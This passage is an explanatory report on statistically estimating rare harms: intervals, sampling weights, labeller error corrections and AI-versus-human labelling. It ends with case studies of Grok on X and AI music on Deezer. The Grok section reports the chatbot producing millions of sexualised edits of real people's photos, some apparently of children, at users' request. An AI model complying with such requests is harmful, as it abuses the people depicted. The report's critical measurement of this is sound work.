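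When there are some positives, the confidence interval can be too narrow. If the low-risk sample contains none, as in nearly a fifth of cases in the earlier two-stratum example, the usual formula treats that stratum's rate as exactly zero, so that stratum adds nothing to the standard error.

Liu simulated this problem at Google. With 1,000 labels, standard errors were on average 40% too small in samples that contained no low-risk positives. With 10,000 labels, the expected number of low-risk positives was 6.7. About a third of samples contained five or fewer, and their standard errors were at least 9% too small. Importance sampling makes this worse because it leaves fewer labels for low-risk content.

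The Agresti–Coull method adds imaginary positives to the sample, which works poorly when done separately in each stratum. In Barnett's lowest-risk stratum, two extra positives would raise the estimate for the whole platform by about 0.08 percentage points, when the true rate was 0.2%.

The stratified Wilson interval makes a smaller adjustment. It calculates a Wilson interval for each stratum at a lower confidence level, then averages the limits using the strata's shares of views. The lower level makes sense because chance is unlikely to push every stratum's estimate in the same direction. If five strata contribute equally to the error, the multiplier for each stratum falls from 1.96 to about 0.88. The smaller multiplier is like adding 0.4 positives to each stratum, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary Wilson interval.

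Liu compared the methods in 4,000 simulations of a population with five strata, similar to YouTube's. Wald intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 labels, and when they missed the true value, they were usually too low. Jeffreys intervals had too little coverage in small samples and tended to be too high. Stratified Wilson intervals had slightly more than 95% coverage, and with about 25,000 labels, they were too high roughly as often as they were too low. Google chose this method for its video sampling, though Liu cautions that no method is best for every problem.

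#### Effective sample size

The approximate effective sample size that Dobi and colleagues track comes from Kish's formula:

effective sample size ≈ (Σ a<sub>i</sub>)² ÷ Σ a<sub>i</sub>²

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the weight of sampled item i. If 9,900 items have weight 1 and the other 100 have weight 100, the sample of 10,000 has an effective size of about 390.

Kish's formula ignores the labels, so it can be badly wrong for rare harms. In Pinterest's simulation, using the risk score made the estimate as precise as 3.4 times as many labels would have without it. But the Kish figure fell from 100% to 43% of the number of labels, which was about eight times too low.

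Applying the same formula to the positives alone is more informative when harm is rare. Suppose a sample contains 20 positives, one of which has 19 times the weight of each of the others. That one item supplies half of the estimated violating views, and the 20 positives give only about as much precision as four equally weighted ones. The relative standard error is about 51%, compared with 22% if all 20 had equal weight.

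#### The bootstrap

Pinterest also uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Dobi and colleagues use the bootstrap because it handles very unequal weights better than the usual formula.

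But the bootstrap can only redraw items already in the sample. If the sample contains no positives, every resample also contains none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For 5 positives in 10,000 views, the bootstrap gives about 0.01% to 0.10%, with a lower upper limit than Wilson's or the exact method's. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that bootstrap intervals from small samples contained the true value too rarely. The method is therefore most useful when a sample contains many positives with unequal weights.

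Pinterest also checks whether a few heavily weighted positives dominate a day's estimate. Anyone with the data can run a simple version of this check by removing the most influential item and recalculating the rate. If the rate halves, readers should know that it depends on one item.

### Repeated views of the same item

Suppose researchers pick 100 videos at random and examine 100 views of each, and one video breaks the rules. All views of a video share the same label, so the sample contains only 100 independent observations. For one violating video in 100, the exact interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. Applying the Wald formula to the 10,000 views as if they were independent, with 100 of them violating, gives a much narrower interval of 1% ± 0.2 percentage points.

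Statisticians call such data clustered. If each cluster contains m observations with correlation ρ between them, the effective sample size is:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the videos, ρ is 1 and the result is 100. Replies in the same chatbot conversation are less strongly related. If each conversation has ten replies and ρ is 0.2, then 10,000 replies give as much information as about 3,600 independent ones.

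A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding together the deviations from the average within each cluster. In the video example, it is ten times the ordinary standard error. But it needs many clusters to work well, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it still had the wrong coverage in small datasets. When there are no positives, it is zero, just like the ordinary standard error.

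If a platform instead samples individual views at random from its full log, the ordinary formulas correctly describe chance error in that period's rate, because each draw is independent even when several sampled views come from the same viral video. Clustering becomes a problem when someone uses the rate to judge whether the platform is getting safer. In the earlier image generator example, ten viral images received nearly all the harmful views. If the number of such images varies randomly around ten, the weekly rate will typically vary by about 32% even if the platform labels every view and changes nothing.

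### Detecting a change

To compare two periods, a platform needs enough labels in each. For random samples of equal size, the number per period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)) ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 sampled views in each period. With 10,000 in each, the power is only about 25%, so a platform that halved its violation rate would usually find no significant change. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.1% to 0.09%, takes about 1.5 million views per period.

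Comparing two published intervals by eye can be misleading. If the platform finds 47 violations in the first 47,000 views and 24 in the second 47,000, the two Wilson intervals overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the violation rate fell.

Averaging over time narrows the confidence interval. In Barnett's test, the standard error for one day was 0.054 percentage points, so the 95% range around a true rate of 0.2% was roughly 0.09% to 0.31%. Averaging 91 independent days reduces the margin of error to about 0.011 points, close to the 0.01 that YouTube reported for its quarterly rates.

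Pinterest compares one seven-day average with another. Dobi and colleagues calculate the smallest relative change that such a comparison can detect with 80% power as about 0.76 times the relative margin of a single day's estimate. This table gives the separate figures behind the range of 5% to 6.5% mentioned earlier, with the daily margins they imply:

| Policy | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change | Implied daily margin |
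|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% | ±8% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% | ±9% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% | ±7% |

Policy C has the fewest labels but the best precision, probably because its violations are more common or its risk scores are better. The number of labels alone is therefore a poor guide to precision. With uniform samples and a rate of 0.1%, detecting a 6% fall would take about 600,000 labels a day.

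These figures assume that errors on different days are unrelated, but Dobi and colleagues warn that they are often correlated, because topics, policies and labelling can drift over several days. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the variance of a weekly average is about 2.4 times as large, and a smallest detectable change of 5% becomes nearly 8%. Pinterest therefore treats its formula as a best case and checks it against past fluctuations. More labels reduce only the sampling error, which is not the main cause of daily variation for many of Pinterest's policies.

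### Many countries and categories

A platform that tracks ten kinds of harm in 20 countries makes 200 comparisons each period. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about ten will still show a significant change. Someone could then publish the largest fall or the largest rise, depending on whether they were looking for good or bad news.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. But each test then needs stronger evidence, so detecting the fall from 0.1% to 0.05% with 80% power would take about 122,000 views per country and period, up from 47,000.

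Upper bounds need a similar correction. For 95% confidence that all 200 bounds hold at once, 3 ÷ n becomes about 8.3 ÷ n. If the platform divides 100,000 labels equally among 20 countries, each gets 5,000, and finding no misuse in one country's sample gives a corrected bound of 0.17%, compared with the uncorrected bound of 0.003% for the whole platform.

A company could reduce this problem by choosing a few main comparisons before looking at the data and labelling the rest as exploratory. For internal alerts, limiting the expected share of alarms that are false may be enough, because staff can check each alarm with a new sample.

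### What a published figure should include

A useful entry for a sample with no violations might read: "0 violations in 100,000 views, sampled at random from 1 billion video views in March. Upper bound 0.003% (exact, one-sided, 95%)." This gives the numerator, the sample size, what the denominator covers, and the interval method. For a weighted sample, the company should also give the number of labels and positives in each stratum, because 20 positives can carry very different amounts of information depending on their strata. If it compares results over time, it should report how many comparisons it made.

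Similar-looking figures can require very different sample sizes. If Meta's upper limits of 0.05% came from the rule of three, a sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough. Snap reports 0.00000% for false information, and it would need a random sample of about 60 million views with no false information for a 95% upper bound to round to that figure.

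## How labelling errors distort a low rate

The intervals described so far allow for chance in the sampling but treat every label as correct. If the labeller makes mistakes, the measured rate is, on average:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 0.1% of views are violating, and the labeller has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly marks 0.09% of all views and wrongly marks almost 0.1%, so the measured rate is 0.19%. A typical Wilson interval runs from 0.12% to 0.30% with 10,000 labels and from 0.18% to 0.20% with a million, so both intervals exclude the true rate of 0.1%.

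The same labeller would do well if violations were common:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of marked views that are violating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 1% |

Imperfect recall affects only real violations, so 90% recall lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth. False positives come from the far larger number of harmless views. Dobi and colleagues point out that the relative error from false positives is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true rate, which has no upper limit. In the example, raising recall to 100% would move the measured rate slightly further from the truth, to 0.20%.

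False positives also make a drop in misuse look smaller than it is. If the true rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate falls by only 24%. If the true rate falls tenfold from 0.01% to 0.001%, the measured rate falls by about 7%.

A stricter labeller would produce fewer false positives but miss more violations, which is why OpenAI accepts some false alarms when it looks for users in distress. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test were right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, only about 1% of those who tested positive would be sick. OpenAI gave no error rates for its own detection system. It put the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%. If that is simply the share the system marked, a false positive rate of 0.005% would make half of those messages false alarms.

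### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A company that knows its labeller's error rates can work backwards to the true rate. The formula above is the same as:

measured rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.899, or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers.

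When harm is rare, the correction subtracts one small number from another of similar size, so it is very sensitive to the false positive rate. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 harmless views and the labeller wrongly marked 10 of them as harmful. The exact 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.16%, even if the company knew the measured rate and the recall perfectly. If the labeller had wrongly marked 20 views, the corrected rate would be about −0.01%.

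Recall matters much less. Checking 100 violating views would estimate it to within about six percentage points, and an error of that size changes the corrected rate by about 7%. Pinterest therefore sizes its validation samples by the number of harmless items it needs.

Corrected rates sometimes come out negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the labeller's error rates for a film catalogue rested on only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a labeller with an estimated false positive rate of 3.2%, based on three mistakes in 94 cases. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. Such a zero means the method couldn't distinguish the true rate from zero, and a company shouldn't report it as a finding of no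 harm.

The correction can't help if the labeller marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The AI grader's written comments often described similar problems, but its scoring form had no suitable category for them, and the pass/fail check didn't use the scores. Recall therefore depends on the whole labelling procedure, and can be zero for a new kind of misuse that the form doesn't cover.

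In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends calculating recall minus the false positive rate before trusting a correction, because the correction divides by this difference and a small divisor magnifies every error. This check isn't enough for rare harms. In the example, the difference is 0.899, close to the maximum of 1, but the correction is still fragile because false positives make up more than half of the measured rate.

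### Why the error rates need the same sampling design

Error rates measured on one set of content may be wrong for another. Fiedler had the AI model Mistral Large judge whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. Its recall minus its false positive rate was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' biology scores with shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

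Platforms face this problem with gold sets, which are collections of expert-labelled items. A gold set usually contains many violations and borderline cases. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 5% of the harmless items in a gold set but only 0.1% of ordinary harmless views. Using the 5% to correct a measured rate of 0.19% would give an estimate of −5.7%.

Exposure prevalence also requires error rates that weight each item by its views. Suppose 1% of harmless items get half of all harmless views, and the labeller wrongly marks as harmful 0.5% of these popular items but 0.1% of the others. Its false positive rate is about 0.10% if every item counts equally, but 0.30% if items are weighted by views. Dobi and colleagues therefore send a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers and weight the results in the same way as the prevalence estimate.

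Checking only the views that the labeller marked as violating takes less work, but it leaves recall unknown. In the example, checking 1,000 of these views would show that about 47% are actually violating, give or take three points. Multiplying that share by the measured rate gives 0.09%, a good estimate of the share of all views that are violating and that the labeller caught. To find the other 0.01%, reviewers would have to search the views marked harmless, of which only about one in 10,000 is violating.

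Reviewers should also not see the AI's verdict before giving their own. The form in the film catalogue study showed them the verdict, which, according to the study, may have pulled them towards the same answer.

### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the average AI label directly:

estimate = average AI label in the large sample + average of (human label − AI label) in the small sample

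Suppose an AI labels a million views and marks 0.19% of them as violations. Reviewers check a random 100,000 of the million. The AI marked 190 of these, but the reviewers find only 100 violations, so the AI's rate in the sample is 0.09 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the AI's overall rate of 0.19% gives an estimate of 0.10%. The method doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate remains valid even if the AI's predictions are poor, though poor predictions add little precision.

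A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the AI labels count:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average AI label in the large sample − average AI label in the small sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best value is about 0.47.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, if AI labels are plentiful, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a share equal to R², the squared correlation between the AI and human labels. For a rare harm, R² is roughly the AI labeller's recall multiplied by the share of items it marks that are violating. Here that is 90% × 47%, so PPI++ would need about 43% fewer human labels.

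The next table applies the standard variance formulas to 100,000 human labels from a random sample, with a true rate of 0.1% and practically unlimited AI labels:

| Method | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 11.6% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 10.5% |
| PPI++ | 7.6% |

With this labeller, two of the three methods that use AI are less precise than using the human labels alone. The benefit of PPI++ also shrinks as the harm becomes rarer. At a true rate of 0.01%, PPI++ would save only about 7% of the human labels. If the true rate stayed at 0.1% but the labeller's false positive rate fell to 0.01%, it would save about 81%. So for rare harms, reducing false positives can help far more than adding AI labels.

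The correction is valid only if the AI's predictions are independent of the human labels used to correct them. If engineers adjust a prompt until it does well on a set of human labels and then use the same labels for the correction, the AI will look more accurate than it is and the interval will be too narrow.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from categories that are common. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports a 17% reduction in the human labels needed to estimate the rate of misinformation in news headlines, but 55% of those headlines were misinformation. The target interval was ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.1%.

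*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) includes a much rarer category, fraudulent payments, which made up 223 of 142,404 card transactions, or about 0.16%. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, prediction-powered inference on a uniform sample gave 95% intervals that contained the true rate in 92.1% of runs, the same as uniform sampling without predictions. Three more elaborate methods used a model's predictions to help choose which transactions to label, and their intervals contained the true rate in only 63% to 82% of runs.

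The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so they were unlikely to enter the sample. Wu and colleagues suspect that these frauds made the problem worse. A run that missed them would underestimate both the fraud rate and the uncertainty of its estimate. This is the same problem as with the low-risk stratum, and it occurred even though half of the selection probability was uniform.

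### How AI labellers compare with people

Pinterest has published some of the most detailed comparisons of labellers in content moderation. It tests labellers against gold sets from its policy specialists, and it launches a prevalence metric only if the AI's results are close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. The table shows results for one unnamed policy as percentage-point differences from a single trained reviewer. Pinterest had tuned the AI prompts to reduce false positives.

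| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 |

The AI majority missed more violations than a single human reviewer, but its false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower, which is usually a good trade when measuring a rare harm. Because a false positive rate can't be negative, the human reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items in this gold set as violations, so human labels are an imperfect standard too.

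Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, tested older models on adult content. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt meant to balance the two kinds of error, had 22.5 points more recall than a single reviewer but a false positive rate 47.7 points higher. The single reviewer's false positive rate was at least 2.8%, because a majority vote of three people had a rate 2.8 points lower, so Gemini wrongly marked more than half of the harmless items. It is unlikely to mark that share of all harmless views as violating, so the gold set is evidently much harder than ordinary content. The set is useful for choosing a labeller, but error rates measured on it shouldn't go into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

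Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. At the first threshold, a labeller with 90% recall would still give almost exactly the right rate, because its false positives would offset the cases it missed.

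But checking whether the threshold has been reached can take a large sample of harmless views. For a measured rate of 0.19%, the threshold is 0.019%. By the rule of three, ruling out a false positive rate that high takes about 16,000 harmless views, all labelled correctly. For a measured rate of 0.01%, it takes about 300,000.

Tian and colleagues also describe how Pinterest checks for changes over time. It tests the AI on newly added gold items to see whether it handles new kinds of content, and retests the same model and prompt on an old gold set, where a change in the results would point to a technical fault. If prevalence suddenly rises, Pinterest relabels the sampled items and sends the most influential positives to specialists before accepting the rise as real.

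An AI labeller that works well in one language may miss most violations in another. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 46 of 500 Bengali posts as hateful, while four AI models marked between 9 and 26. The models therefore found at most 20% to 57% of the posts that people marked, depending on the model. A platform that used such a labeller worldwide could report less hate speech in Bengali only because the labeller recognised less of it.

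Having people check only the AI's least confident labels might miss some labelling errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared TikTok hate speech classifiers trained on human and AI labels. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on one AI's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on another's.

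### When the reviewers or the rules change

A change in either error rate changes the published figure even if users see the same content. In December 2025, Meta reported that prevalence had risen in the third quarter for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. It attributed the rises largely to improved reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook.

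The formula shows how small such a change can be. Instagram's nudity rate, mentioned earlier, rose from about 0.065% to 0.10%, which Meta also attributed to reviewing. An increase in recall from 60% to 92% would be enough to cause this rise, as would three or four extra false positives per 10,000 harmless views. Meta's explanation doesn't include either error rate, so readers can't tell which occurred. If better training mainly raised recall, the earlier figures were too low, and Instagram users had been seeing about 50% more nudity than Meta had reported.

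The move to AI labelling could cause larger jumps. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems caught more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Those systems enforce the rules rather than measure prevalence, but if a new labeller doubled recall on the prevalence sample, the published rate could roughly double as soon as it was introduced.

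When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the gold set under the new rules and count how many labels change. Because gold sets contain so many borderline items, this count overstates the effect on ordinary views and can't replace relabelling a random sample.

Even with fixed rules, experts may disagree about what breaks them. OpenAI reports that clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. At Pinterest, most of the AI's false positives are borderline material rather than plainly harmless content. Publishing separate rates for clear and borderline violations would show how much of a figure depends on where reviewers draw the line.

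### Adding a label for AI origin

A measure of AI misuse needs a second label, for whether AI made the item, and this label can be wrong too. A detector guesses the origin from the content. A provenance mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, comes from the tool that made the item. Marks may produce few false positives, but many AI-made items have no mark because some tools don't add them and people can remove them.

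Suppose a platform has 10 million views, of which 10,000 are violating, and AI made the content in 1,000 of those. AI also made 1% of the content in harmless views. The labeller has the same error rates for harm as before, and the AI detector has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. (All of these numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated.)

| What was viewed | Views | Marked as both violating and AI-generated |
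|---|---|---|
| Violating, AI-generated | 1,000 | 720 |
| Violating, not AI-generated | 9,000 | 405 |
| Harmless, AI-generated | 99,900 | 80 |
| Harmless, not AI-generated | 9,890,100 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,700 |

The measured rate is 0.017%, but the true rate is 0.01%, and most of the labelled views don't belong in the category. If the platform instead relied on provenance marks that identified 30% of AI content and never misidentified anything else, it would count about 300 views, or 0.003%. The first method's result would be nearly six times the second's for the same content.

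The platform can reduce the error by having people confirm the violations first and then running the AI detector only on those. The detector would mark 12.5% of the confirmed violating views as AI-generated, and the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10%, the true share. This correction is more stable than the one for harm because AI content is not rare among the violations, but it still needs a fair number of them. With 100 confirmed violations, the 95% interval for the AI share would run from about 1% to 19%, even if the detector's error rates were known exactly.

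Those error rates must be measured on violating content from the platform itself. A detector that does well on clean test images may do worse on cropped screenshots, and scammers have more reason than other users to remove provenance marks. If AI-generated scams are harder to recognise than other AI content, a correction based on ordinary posts will leave the estimate too low.

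## What outputs and views show about the same AI content

When an AI system posts under its own name, people can tell where the content came from without a detector. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. A user can tag it under someone's photo and ask for a change, and Grok posts the edited image as a public reply. Each of these images is both an output and a post, so a share of them is a share of both outputs and posts.

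### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, and many used it to undress or sexualise the people in them. Requests surged two days later, after Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January.

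The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that were likely of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, so CCDH estimated that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that were likely of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these results.

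The first estimate has a 95% margin of error of only about 31,000. The second, 23,338, is based on 101 images and has an exact interval of about 19,000 to 28,000, so its last three digits are not meaningful.

That interval covers only random sampling error. If labellers wrongly marked one in 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes and the estimate would be some 4,600 too high. CCDH counted only people who were "clearly under the age of 18", which should limit false positives but probably left out some older teenagers. It is also unclear how many labels a person checked. The Decoder's table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* said the sample was manually reviewed. Any error in the 4.6 million total would change both estimates in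 proportion. The total also excludes images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

#### Why the estimates differ

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to check 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. People then reviewed a selection. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, and the journalists scaled this up to an estimated total of 1.8 million.

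In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and used Google's Gemini to describe them. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53%. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported her estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

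| Analysis | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

With samples this large, chance explains almost none of the spread. The biggest cause of the gap between CCDH and the Times is probably that the Times counted only women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts CCDH's figure for women at almost two million, or about 43% of all the images, which would close nearly the whole gap. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. Applying that share to CCDH's 65% gives 53%, which would close only half the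 gap. The Times also described its estimate as conservative.

Six of the eight days in Bouchaud's window also came before the surge, when people may have been asking Grok for different things.

Oh's figures are hard to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 sexualised images an hour were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, but the Times' count averages over 20,000. Oh reports the highest share of sexualised images but fewer per hour than CCDH's average of about 11,400. Either that day was unusually quiet or her collection missed a lot of images.

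A keyword search can raise the share further. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 image requests from one hour on 7 January, and 98% of those about women were sexualised. But limits on X's data interface meant the researchers had to search by keyword, so the percentage mostly reflects their search terms. It also counts requests, many of which produce nothing. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok responded to 62% of requests of all kinds.

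The estimates for children vary more. Gemini classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Two percent of 4.6 million is about 92,000, four times CCDH's figure, but the 2% includes people in ordinary clothes and some who may have been 18. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's figure was 0.5%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Bouchaud's count leaves out boys and would also miss any child Gemini had classified as an adult.

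None of these figures measures the rate of non-consensual images. CCDH counted swimwear as revealing clothing. It did not look at the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexualised before Grok edited it, or whether the person depicted had agreed.

#### After the restrictions

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The number of such images presumably fell further than the share, because the paywall reduced the total number of images Grok made.

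*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covered a later period, from 19 February to 27 March, and used a stricter definition. A case counted only if a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The researchers' accounts opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the newest conversations, about 2 million in all. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases. One person checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

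In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these cases lowers the estimate to 2.94%, so the published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects doubt about consent and isn't a confidence interval. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 2.9% to 3.2%.

Missed cases could matter more than either. Fontana and colleagues consider them rare because the model's recall was about 98% in a validation sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. But the full data had about 18 unflagged conversations for every flagged one. A recall of 98% suggests that one of the 100 unflagged conversations was a missed case. If so, it represents about 470 others in the full data, and the true share is closer to 4%. One case in 100 is very weak evidence, so the number missed could also be much smaller or several times larger.

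The share is also uncertain because 1,436 conversations have missing images, and users or moderators may have been more likely to delete abusive pictures. If all 1,436 conversations were abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't show the effect of X's restrictions, because most of what CCDH counted might not have met the later definition. AI Forensics' figure, which fell from 53% to below 10%, is a better guide. The 3% also depends on the denominator, since the 1,526 cases were 3% of conversations with an image but only about 0.07% of all the Grok conversations collected.

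### What view counts would add

All these percentages count every image equally, whether one person saw it or a million did. The closest data on views cover Grok's replies in general, most of which are text. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 replies from March to May 2025. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, probably because about four in five requests were made inside existing threads, where casual readers seldom look.

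A median is a poor guide to the total, though. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in a different sample, from March to October 2025. A median of zero and an average of 39 can both be right if a few replies get most of the likes.

If 99% of CCDH's estimated three million sexualised images got 44 views each and the other 1% got 10,000 each (an invented split), the total would be about 430 million views, and the top 1% of images would account for 70% of them. An estimate based only on the median of 44 views would be 132 million.

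If CCDH had had a view count for each image in its sample, it could have weighted its existing labels by those counts to estimate the sexualised share of views of Grok's images. Repeated counts would also show how far removal limited views. According to South West Londoner, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. Few people saw the others if X removed them within minutes, but if removal took a week, they may already have had most of the views they would ever get.

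Even then, calculating a share of all views on X would require X's total. That total was probably changing fast. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product announced record engagement over four days in early January but did not mention the images. Outsiders have had trouble getting data from X. Fontana and colleagues applied for access under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, and X declined. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems.

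### AI music on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer publishes AI-generated music's share of both uploads and plays. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement, Wendel (2026) says that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that AI tracks had exceeded half of daily uploads for the first time that summer.

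AI tracks' share of streams is 17 to 50 times smaller than their share of uploads, but the two percentages cover different sets of tracks. The upload share covers one day's new arrivals, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of human recordings. A new song by an unknown human band would also do badly against old hits. To find out how much AI origin affects streaming, Deezer would need to compare AI and human tracks uploaded in the same month.

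The share of streams is low partly because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share is weak evidence about what listeners like. Both percentages count AI tracks that the detector misses as human music.

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, with plays faked to collect royalties. If that share still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, and the raw stream count overstates them almost sevenfold. Bots can also distort social media views. They raise exposure prevalence when they open harmful posts and lower it when they open harmless ones, even though people see the same content either way.

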